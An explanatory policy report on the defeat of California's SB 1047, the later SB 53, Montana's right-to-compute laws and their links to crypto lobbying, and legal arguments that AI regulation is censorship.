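California's SB 1047 was the first major AI safety bill that a16z helped to defeat. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August by about three votes to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. a16z was the bill's loudest opponent. It is harder to say whether the firm was also the most important one, because Newsom had his own reasons to reject the bill and some of its other opponents were much closer to him.

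### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, an open letter to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator, that no model then available to the public had reached 10^26 operations.

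SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

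Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. It had to publish the protocol but could leave out trade secrets and other sensitive passages. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check its compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported dangers.

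The bill did not require a licence to train or release a model. Its main sanction was a lawsuit by the attorney general. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model that barely crossed the threshold, the first penalty could be about $10 million, on top of any damages.

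### How the bill changed in the legislature

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The first defined covered models by computing power alone. Legislators then added the $100 million cost threshold so that the law would not extend to small companies as computing became cheaper. The bill also originally created a Frontier Model Division, a state agency that would have reviewed developers' certifications and set up accreditation for auditors, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Anthropic asked for the division to be removed, and the final bill instead had a nine-member board with a narrower role.

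Anthropic also asked for the change that Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes as the most significant. The earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Brookings reads the amended bill as requiring the state to wait until critical harm was imminent or had happened. The final text limits the large penalties in this way, but not its clause on court orders, so the attorney general may have kept some power to act early.

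### The campaign against the bill

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February, months before the startup investors became vocal, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Their opposition had little effect at first, and the state Senate approved the bill 32 to 1 in May.

a16z's public campaign followed in June. Anjney Midha, one of the firm's partners, gave its case in a podcast interview that the firm published as Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. He said that founders and investors felt blindsided, that startups would leave the state, and that there should be "zero liability at the model layer". This was a blunter form of the firm's position that government should regulate use, not development. He also asked listeners to phone their representatives in the Assembly, California's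 lower house.

Two days later Y Combinator published a letter from more than 140 founders of AI startups. Its policy head, Luther Lowe, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech" and said it had come together in under 48 hours (Gardiner and Korte, 2024, *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento*). a16z published its own *Little Tech Agenda* two weeks after the letter. In July Wiener went to Y Combinator to take questions from founders, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a surprise appearance to attack the bill.

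The firm also lobbied privately. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, an article fiercely critical of a16z, the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reports that other opponents also hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor.

National Democrats joined the opposition in August. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener, noting that she rarely gave the state legislature her views (Lofgren, 2024). Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns (Wiener, 2024). On 15 August, she and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom, claiming among other things that the bill would force developers to follow federal testing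 guidance that did not exist. The bill's supporters answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill contained no such requirement and that the federal standards agency had published guidance in July. The former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi then opposed the bill too. Many people in California politics suspected that Pelosi had another motive, since Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and her daughter was a likely rival for it.

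OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that AI rules should come from the federal government and that a patchwork of state laws would drive companies away. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of his statement. Meta and Google also sent letters. In late August, eight organisations, including the R Street Institute and the trade group NetChoice, asked for a veto, arguing that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" (NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, 2024).

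California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but don't divide its spending among them, so they don't show how much was spent on SB 1047. Google spent the most on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, more than $10.7 million, which CalMatters (2024) found was the largest quarterly sum in a decade. But nearly $10 million of that went to two associations that ran advertisements against bills to make technology companies pay for journalism, leaving about $1 million for everything else Google lobbied on, including SB 1047. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in spring 2024, according to CalMatters' *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. The internet industry as a whole spent $57 million on dozens of bills in 2024, according to GovTech's *How Big Tech Won Big Against Regulation in California This Year*.

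### Could developers go to jail?

Y Combinator's letter made the most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim was based on a clause then in the bill, which required a developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, which critical harms its model might reasonably cause and how far its safety protocol might fail to prevent them.

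But perjury in California requires willfully stating something as true while knowing it is false. A developer who failed to foresee a misuse could not have lied about it. Wiener made this point in July and called the claim a scare tactic. Brookings agrees, and adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is hard to prove.

a16z's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, made a more careful argument in a letter of 2 August. In it, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) concedes that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. Ramaswamy's objection was that company officers would have to swear to judgement calls about uncertain dangers, and might face prosecution if they left out some dire but unlikely outcome. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and the certificates would then be of little use to anyone. He pointed to research on company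 disclosures to the SEC, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure made analysts' decisions worse.

This is a sensible objection to making people swear to forecasts, but it doesn't support what Y Combinator told founders, or Midha's remarks in June about criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad". The legislature removed the criminal penalty in August, so anyone still warning about jail in September was describing an old version of the bill. The final version required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, and lying in it would have brought civil liability.

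### Did developers have to prove their models safe?

Midha also said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" to cause any of the harms described in the bill. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), from a group of think tanks and individuals, used the word "guarantee." No developer could meet such a standard, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do.

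The bill never set that standard. When Midha spoke, it required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Within six weeks, a16z had shifted from calling the standard impossible to calling it vague. In August, Ramaswamy quoted the bill's sentence about certainty and complained that, short of certainty, the bill gave no guidance on what reasonable assurance meant.

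The second complaint was fairer, and legislators responded by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for hundreds of years. They also listed factors a court should consider, such as whether the developer had followed its own protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar companies. Brookings thinks the change probably made the bill more legally certain but somewhat less rigorous.

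Wiener was not always accurate either. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but according to Brookings, that restriction, or something close to it, came later. At least until August, his opponents had reason to worry about lawsuits over safety practices alone.

### The objections that survive

The strongest objection to SB 1047 is the one about open models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it loses control over how others use the model. The bill would have required developers to test for dangers that later modifications might create and to take reasonable care to prevent them. Brookings notes that committed individuals could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that publishing a dangerous model was itself careless.

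Supporters could reply that the law should do exactly this if the model really can help someone build a biological weapon. Existing negligence law might lead to the same verdict without SB 1047. But a company like Meta, which gives away its Llama models, could not be sure how a jury would judge it and might publish less as a result. Startups that rely on free models would then have less to build on, even though the bill placed no duties on them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese open models took the lead during 2025 even though the bill failed.

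The related claim about a "kill switch" had more merit than Wiener acknowledged. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, because nobody can switch off a model on other people's computers. Wiener answered that the requirement applied only to models a developer still controlled. The June text, however, applied that limit to copies and modified versions but not to "a covered model". Ramaswamy's objection to this omission was reasonable in early August, but the final amendments had added the missing words by the end of the month.

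The threshold is another real difficulty. Midha argued that computing gets cheaper so quickly that a limit on operations would soon catch small companies, and he agreed with his interviewer that an old Macintosh had once counted as a dangerous supercomputer. The $100 million condition largely addresses this, because as computing gets cheaper, a developer has to use more of it to spend that much. Ramaswamy replied that several of a16z's startups had already raised more than $100 million. But the condition applied to the cost of training a single model, and a company that can spend that much on one model does not resemble the five people in a garage whom the firm usually invokes. Ramaswamy also counted three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, although that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

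NetChoice and its allies made a better practical point when they objected that the bill measured cost by average market prices for cloud computing. Those averages are hard to establish because big customers negotiate private discounts. A deeper problem is that neither money nor computing measures danger directly. As methods improve, developers can build a model with the same abilities for less money, so an equally dangerous model may fall below the bill's threshold. Few opponents dwelt on this problem, since the obvious remedy is to regulate more models.

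### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or using sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He said future rules should be based on evidence about how AI was developing.

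The second objection resembles a16z's preference for regulating use, but Newsom did not adopt the rest of the firm's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress failed to act. He did not mention perjury, proof of safety, startups or open models in his message.

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, the bill's supporters doubted that anyone sincerely wanted it to cover small models too. The legislature had narrowed the bill because opponents feared for small developers. Newsom could still have believed his own argument, but that is difficult to reconcile with his failure to ask for a broader bill. People who knew Sacramento offered other explanations. California depends heavily on income tax from the technology industry, and Newsom was thinking about running for president,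 for which he would need donors. According to Astral Codex Ten, a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

### How much a16z mattered

Martin Casado, the a16z partner who argued against the bill most persistently, said afterwards that venture capitalists should not drive the conversation about regulation, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). He was probably right that he was driving it. Lovely traces how claims spread from a16z's campaign to more respected people. Li attacked the kill switch, Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress, and OpenAI cited Pelosi. A16z had invested in Li's own startup, which her article did not disclose. This doesn't show that a16z supplied her opinion, since other advocates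 of open models had the same worry.

There is much less evidence that a16z changed the governor's mind. In May, weeks before Midha's interview, Newsom had already told an AI symposium that California would put itself in a perilous position if it over-regulated and chased "a shiny object". The legislature passed the bill even though a16z had urged its listeners to lobby against it. Other opponents also had better access to Newsom. Ron Conway, an investor who fought the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had rallied technology companies behind him. Pelosi was close to the governor and praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it. Even the bill's supporters at Astral Codex Ten, who call a16z's campaign dishonest, think other opponents also mattered a great deal and that some may have had more influence with politicians than a16z did.

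Newsom might well have vetoed the bill without a16z's involvement. The firm more likely contributed by turning a dispute over a state bill into a cause for founders, which made opposition look like more than the self-interest of Google and Meta. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said the venture capital industry had been able to activate a network of AI companies, according to Pluribus News.

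### SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom promised new legislation and set up a working group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li. Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which his office presented as a way to turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, published safety plan, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. Instead of using SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold, it reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which makes it much harder to argue that the law burdens startups. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audits, the checks on cloud customers, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable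 risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of the law's requirements, such as failing to publish a safety plan or follow it, but SB 53 creates no new liability for the harm a model causes.

SB 53 met milder opposition than SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers include Google and Amazon, opposed the bill again. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as compliant, and a16z complained that the law would encourage other states to write their own. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, though Congress could still override it. The opponents of SB 1047 had kept liability and audits out of California law, but SB 53 still regulates the development of AI models, which they had opposed on principle.

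a16z and Y Combinator meanwhile made their alliance more formal. They led a new coalition, the American Innovators Network, which advertised in 2025 against AB 1064, a California bill on AI companions for children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

### What came from crypto

Most of the campaign was ordinary Sacramento lobbying. Companies threatened to leave the state, hired people who knew the governor and asked friendly members of Congress to write letters. The NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024), from the national association of venture capital firms, is typical of the letters trade associations send about bills they oppose. None of the eight groups on NetChoice's letter was a crypto trade group. Midha and Casado invested in software infrastructure for a16z and were not part of its crypto team.

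There are a few links to crypto. Ramaswamy worked at a crypto company before becoming a16z's lawyer, and Y Combinator put Coinbase through its startup programme in 2012, though it has done the same for thousands of other companies. Ramaswamy's complaint about vagueness is a closer parallel. He argued that developers would not know what the law required until judges interpreted it, and cited Supreme Court cases on fair notice, much as Coinbase had complained that the SEC never told it the rules. But businesses in every industry make that argument, and his letter never mentions cryptocurrency.

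a16z itself later put the two subjects together. In Andreessen Horowitz's *The Precautionary Empire*, the firm gives SB 1047 as an example of overreach and lists crypto among the other technologies that suffer from it. Yet it blames the backlash against social media companies, which led politicians to treat every new technology like Big Tech. On that account, crypto and AI were fellow victims of a quarrel about Facebook, and the AI fight did not grow out of the crypto fight.

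The one part of the case against SB 1047 that was specific to the tech industry drew on older disputes over computing. Ramaswamy compared a kill switch to a backdoor in encryption, which criminals can use as easily as the government can, and compared the bill's threshold to the export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. Programmers of the cypherpunk generation had fought over both encryption and export controls before Bitcoin existed. These comparisons were a small part of a long letter, and Newsom did not take them up.

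## Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 targeted rules that had not yet been written, whereas SB 1047's opponents were fighting an existing bill. The act created a statutory right to own and use computing resources, and government may limit that right only under a strict test. Its sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had sponsored a law to protect crypto miners two years earlier, so Montana is a good place to check whether a legal idea moved from crypto to AI.

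### The right to mine

Bitcoin mining, the computation that earns new coins, uses a lot of electricity, and large mines can be loud. One Montana county had required miners to use clean power, according to Route Fifty's *Legislators propose bills to back data centers, legislate blockchain technology* (2025). Zolnikov's bill, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 178* (2023), took away much of local governments' power to regulate mining. Cities and counties may not impose requirements on mining businesses that they don't also impose on data centres, or keep those businesses out of industrial zones. They may not stop people from mining at home, except through existing noise ordinances. The bill also barred extra taxes on crypto payments and electricity rates that unduly discriminate against miners.

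At the Senate hearing on 2 February 2023, two speakers from the Satoshi Action Fund, a Bitcoin advocacy group, supported the bill, according to the Montana Senate's *Minutes* (2023). The Montana branch of Americans for Prosperity, a national group that campaigns against regulation in general, also supported it. The Montana League of Cities and Towns, the state's American Civil Liberties Union and the Montana Environmental Information Center opposed it. The House passed the bill 64 to 35, and supporters thanked the Satoshi Action Fund for its work, according to Blockworks' *Montana Crypto Mining Bill Passes House, Headed to Governor’s Desk*.

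Arkansas passed a similar law the same spring. In 2024, after residents complained about noise from cryptocurrency mines, its legislators returned some power to local governments.

### From mining to computing

Zolnikov was also the only sponsor of SB 212, the Right to Compute Act. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) records that the Senate passed it 50 to 0 and the House 61 to 38, and that the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) treats the mining law as Zolnikov's first step in the same debate.

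There is less evidence about who supported the bill. LegiScan gives the dates of two hearings but doesn't list the witnesses. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) says the group supported the act, so the group is a documented backer of both Montana laws. *Right to compute explained*, by Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault, gives the credit to Tanner Avery and colleagues at the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, and doesn't mention any crypto group. Barkley and Chinault work for the Abundance Institute, which promotes such laws around the country, and both previously worked at the Mercatus Center.

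The two laws also work differently. SB 178 mostly requires local governments to treat miners like other industrial users of computers and electricity. SB 212 requires government to justify any restriction on "computational resources", which it defines broadly enough to include cryptography, machine learning, sensors and ordinary software. In *Right to compute*, the Mountain States Policy Center welcomed it as protection for blockchain nodes as well as AI. Zolnikov himself talked about AI, telling the Daily Montanan in *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way."

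### How a court would judge a testing rule

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass in US constitutional law. MultiState notes that strict scrutiny is generally reserved for the most fundamental rights, such as freedom of speech. Courts usually uphold business regulation if the legislature had any rational reason for it.

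Suppose a Montana agency ordered developers to test powerful AI models before release for their ability to help build biological weapons, and a developer sued. The court would first ask whether the order was a "government action" under the act. The definition includes any rule, condition, "test" or "permit" that restricts the common or intended use of computing resources by their owner or the owner's invitees. The order would probably qualify if it kept the developer from offering its model to customers until it had run the tests. A duty to publish a safety plan might not, since the developer could release the model anyway.

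The next step is less predictable because the act's wording can be read in two ways. It applies to restrictions on lawful computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge could read those words as describing every such restriction. The state would argue that they are an extra condition, so the developer must first prove that testing infringes its rights. On that reading, the act adds much less to existing constitutional law, and the developer would probably have to argue that its model's code is speech.

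If the developer got past this, the state would have to name a compelling interest. The act gives a non-exhaustive list of four examples, including preventing fraud and protecting people from deepfakes. Preventing mass deaths isn't on the list, but a court would almost certainly accept it as an interest "of the highest order".

The state would then need evidence that the tests were necessary. It could point to dangerous abilities in existing models, such as the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos, and argue that only tests before release would catch the next case in time. The developer would answer that the state could punish misuse instead, or ask for a published plan. The state's best reply is that no later penalty can recall a model that anyone can download. Its order would have a fair chance in court if it covered only frontier models and a few specified dangers, but an order to test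 every AI system sold in Montana would probably fail.

The act doesn't say who may sue or what a court should do about a violation. A developer could still ask a judge to declare the order invalid, or raise the act as a defence if the state tried to enforce the order. Supporters of a similar bill in New Hampshire disagreed about how much this matters. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) says the bill would give innovators a way to seek redress, while Chinault's *Testimony in Support of HB 1124* suggests adding a section on how people could dispute a violation.

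The developer's case would be much weaker if the legislature, rather than an agency, had required the tests. The act's definition of government action includes "any law", but one legislature can't ordinarily bind the next, and courts usually let a later, more specific statute prevail over an earlier general one. The act declares that the Montana constitution's protections for property and expression already include the right to compute, but judges decide what the constitution means, and they don't have to agree. Unless they do, the act mainly restrains agencies, cities and counties, and a future legislature can write an exception for AI safety rules.

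### AI in critical infrastructure

The act also contains a small safety rule. When a "critical" AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the organisation using the system must write a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised standard such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the rule. MultiState counts 22 categories of facility, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks.

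This duty is light, and it falls on the operator of the dam or refinery, not on the company that built the model. The operator writes the policy after starting to use the system, and the act includes no deadline, inspection or penalty. A system counts as critical only if it makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The act exempts cybersecurity tools, and also chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

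The original version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212*, introduced by Zolnikov, required operators to be able to disable the AI's control over the facility. MultiState explains that they would have had to return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this duty. westernmt.news reported that the new law required a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews, but the final text requires neither. The original also limited compelling interests to those "in public health or safety". Legislators deleted that limit, so Montana can also defend a rule on other grounds, such as preventing fraud.

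### The model bill and other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a mostly conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, turned Montana's law into a template. R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls the two "essentially identical", and the preamble in ALEC's *Communications and Technology / Model Policies* opens with the same words as Montana's. In March 2026, ALEC included the model bill among seven proposals in an AI toolkit for state lawmakers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

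Few states have followed Montana. Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025, HB 2342, which stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home. MultiState says the bill was aimed more at crypto miners, though it also covers AI, so it falls between Montana's two laws.

New Hampshire has come closest to copying Montana's act, but it hasn't enacted a version. In 2025 its House killed CACR 6, a constitutional amendment that would have bound future legislatures, which an ordinary statute cannot do. A statutory version, HB 1124, won a 15 to 0 committee vote and passed the House in March 2026 (New Hampshire General Court, *HB1124*, 2026). On 14 May the Senate sent the bill to interim study, which usually ends a bill's chances for the session. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, had urged legislators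 to pass it. NetChoice, the trade group that had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, also backed the bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026).

An Ohio House committee approved an amended HB 392 on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August. South Carolina's H. 4657 was still in a House committee in March 2026.

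Crypto's part in this wider campaign looks small. The groups promoting the bills are mostly free-market organisations that oppose regulation in many industries. Adam Thierer, a scholar of permissionless innovation now at R Street, says he has advocated a right to compute "in a broad sense" for 34 years, far longer than Bitcoin has existed. He also says he didn't help write the original bill. Zolnikov had earlier succeeded with a crypto mining law that declared a right to use computers in a particular way, and it may have suggested the form of the later law. The later law's strict test comes from constitutional law.

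### The case for and against

Barkley and Chinault share a16z's preference for regulating use, and they extend it to the ownership of powerful general-purpose computers. They especially distrust rules based on computing power because such rules apply whether or not anyone has done harm. They imagine a family that needs special approval for its home server and say that SB 1047 "moved in this direction". This is an exaggeration, since the bill covered only very expensive models and didn't require a licence. They concede that its thresholds were meant for the largest developers but fear that later legislators would lower them.

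The stronger argument for these laws concerns official discretion and came out of the debanking dispute. Montana's definition of a government action covers policies and "administrative practice" as well as published rules, so a state agency that quietly held up a lawful use of computing might have to justify itself in court. The act can't give the same recourse to the companies that complained about the FDIC, because it binds only state and local government.

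The act's list of compelling interests is odd for a law about a fundamental right, because it covers deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, which are among the uses of computing that voters most dislike. Freedom of speech matters mainly for unpopular speech, and a right to compute with exceptions for unpopular computing protects individuals less than its name suggests.

The main AI safety objection is that such a law demands proof before anyone knows which rules will be needed. Chinault told New Hampshire legislators that restrictions should rest on "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk". But developers test a model before release partly to find out whether it is dangerous, so a state that must first demonstrate the danger would need the test results before it could require the tests. Evidence from earlier models can help, though it will be weakest for a new kind of danger. *The Journal*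 (2025), published by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, denies that the law ties regulators' hands and says it only makes government show that regulation is required. That burden may be tolerable for ordinary business rules, but it is harder to defend where the first clear demonstration of harm could be a catastrophe.

Some supporters want these laws to replace AI safety rules. In November 2025 the Abundance Institute presented slides to a committee of Montana legislators. The slides, *AI* (2025), listed the right to compute among the policies to follow, and two bills on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among those "not to follow".

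### Effects so far

No right-to-compute law appears to have stopped an AI rule, and no known court decision applies Montana's. Montana has no frontier safety law for its act to block, and the act has no force in California, where SB 53 applies. Congress could also override both the act and the state AI laws it was meant to prevent. In the same session, Montana's legislators still considered narrower AI bills on deepfakes, health insurers' use of AI and people's rights to their own likeness, and Zolnikov co-sponsored bills on all three subjects.

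The first serious lawsuit over a right-to-compute law may concern data centres rather than AI models. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 473 bills on data centres in the 2026 legislatures and found that about 11% created or increased incentives for building them, down from about 32% in his earlier count. Montana's law lets government act against nuisances such as noise, but a county that banned all new data centres would have to show that no milder measure would work.

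## The argument that AI regulation is censorship

Under Montana's right-to-compute law, a developer fighting a testing rule might have to argue that its code is speech. Other opponents of AI rules make that argument directly under the First Amendment, and many say more broadly that AI regulation is censorship. They may mean that code is speech, so nobody should need the government's permission to publish it, or that a model's output is speech, so the law can't punish a company for what its chatbot writes. Or they may mean that officials privately pressure developers to suppress views they dislike, or that rules against biased AI force the state's ideology on developers.

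These claims need separate answers, because a law can raise one without the others. None of them automatically wins a case. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny, the test Montana borrowed, to laws that single out speech for its content. A law that has another aim but happens to burden speech faces intermediate scrutiny. It passes if it serves an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary.

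### Code as speech, from encryption to Tornado Cash

Programmers won the first important rulings on code as speech in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a licence, and posting a program online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, so he sued with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas. It therefore found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official approval before speaking, and that they gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

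Advocates still cite *Bernstein*, but it isn't binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, the government loosened its export rules in January 2000, and that panel never ruled. The majority had also stressed that it was not calling all software expressive.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code but needed a licence to post most of the programs. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, and it sent the case back without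 striking down the rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court relied on the same distinction between code's expression and its function to uphold an order against a magazine publisher who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

Crypto advocates took up the argument in August 2022, when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' deposits so that outsiders can't trace who withdrew what. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen tokens. After the code disappeared from the hosting site GitHub, the cryptographer Matthew Green reposted it for teaching, with EFF representing him. The Treasury soon announced that Americans were free to copy, publish and discuss the code, which gave the advocates what they wanted on this point without a court ruling.

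Americans still could not use the program. Six users sued, with funding from Coinbase, and won on appeal in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024. The appeals court based its decision on the wording of the sanctions law, not on free speech. The law lets the Treasury block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and the judges held that Tornado Cash's core programs were not property because nobody could own them, change them or switch them off. The trial judge had rejected the users' free-speech claim, and the appeals court did not revive it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

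The speech argument also failed in the criminal case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers. In September 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected his First Amendment defence because the charges concerned what the software did, not any ideas it expressed. A jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

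These cases give AI developers some protection for publishing source code but not much for running it. A model's weights are harder to classify. Researchers study published weights, but nobody reads billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, so the comparison with a musical score is strained. Even if a court treated weights as speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about a model's ability to help build a pathogen, because the rule would target what the model does. A developer could reply that a language model's function is to produce words, so a rule about its function is a rule about speech. That argument depends on whether a model's output counts as speech.

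### Chatbots, deepfakes and "nudification"

The best-known ruling on that question came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which she filed after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The company's lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, pointed to earlier cases in which plaintiffs had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," he wrote, according to Courthouse News.

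On 21 May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. The case ended without a decision on whether the output was speech, because the parties settled and Conway confirmed the dismissal on 7 January 2026, according to Legal Newsline. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court will review it.

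The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway's analysis was cursory. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), finds "a mountain of case-law precedent" on the company's side. Those precedents mostly concern songs, films and games whose human authors chose the words, but nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences that Setzer read. The argument that Conway partly accepted is stronger, because a reader's right to receive information doesn't obviously depend on a person having written it.

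Courts have been more willing to protect people who publish AI output as their own. Christopher Kohls used AI to make parody videos of Kamala Harris, and California then passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI content about candidates around elections. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law*). Mendez thought the state could rely on counter-speech. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supports such laws, answered that counter-speech "is not an adequate remedy" (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*). A viewer who believes a fake recording has no particular reason to look for a correction.

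Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 because it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). Mendez also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required platforms to remove such content, but did so under Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post (The Washington Times, 2025). California appealed that September, and both sides had filed briefs over AB 2655 by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. AI developers can infer little about their own position from the victory, because Kohls was a human speaker and the laws singled out political content.

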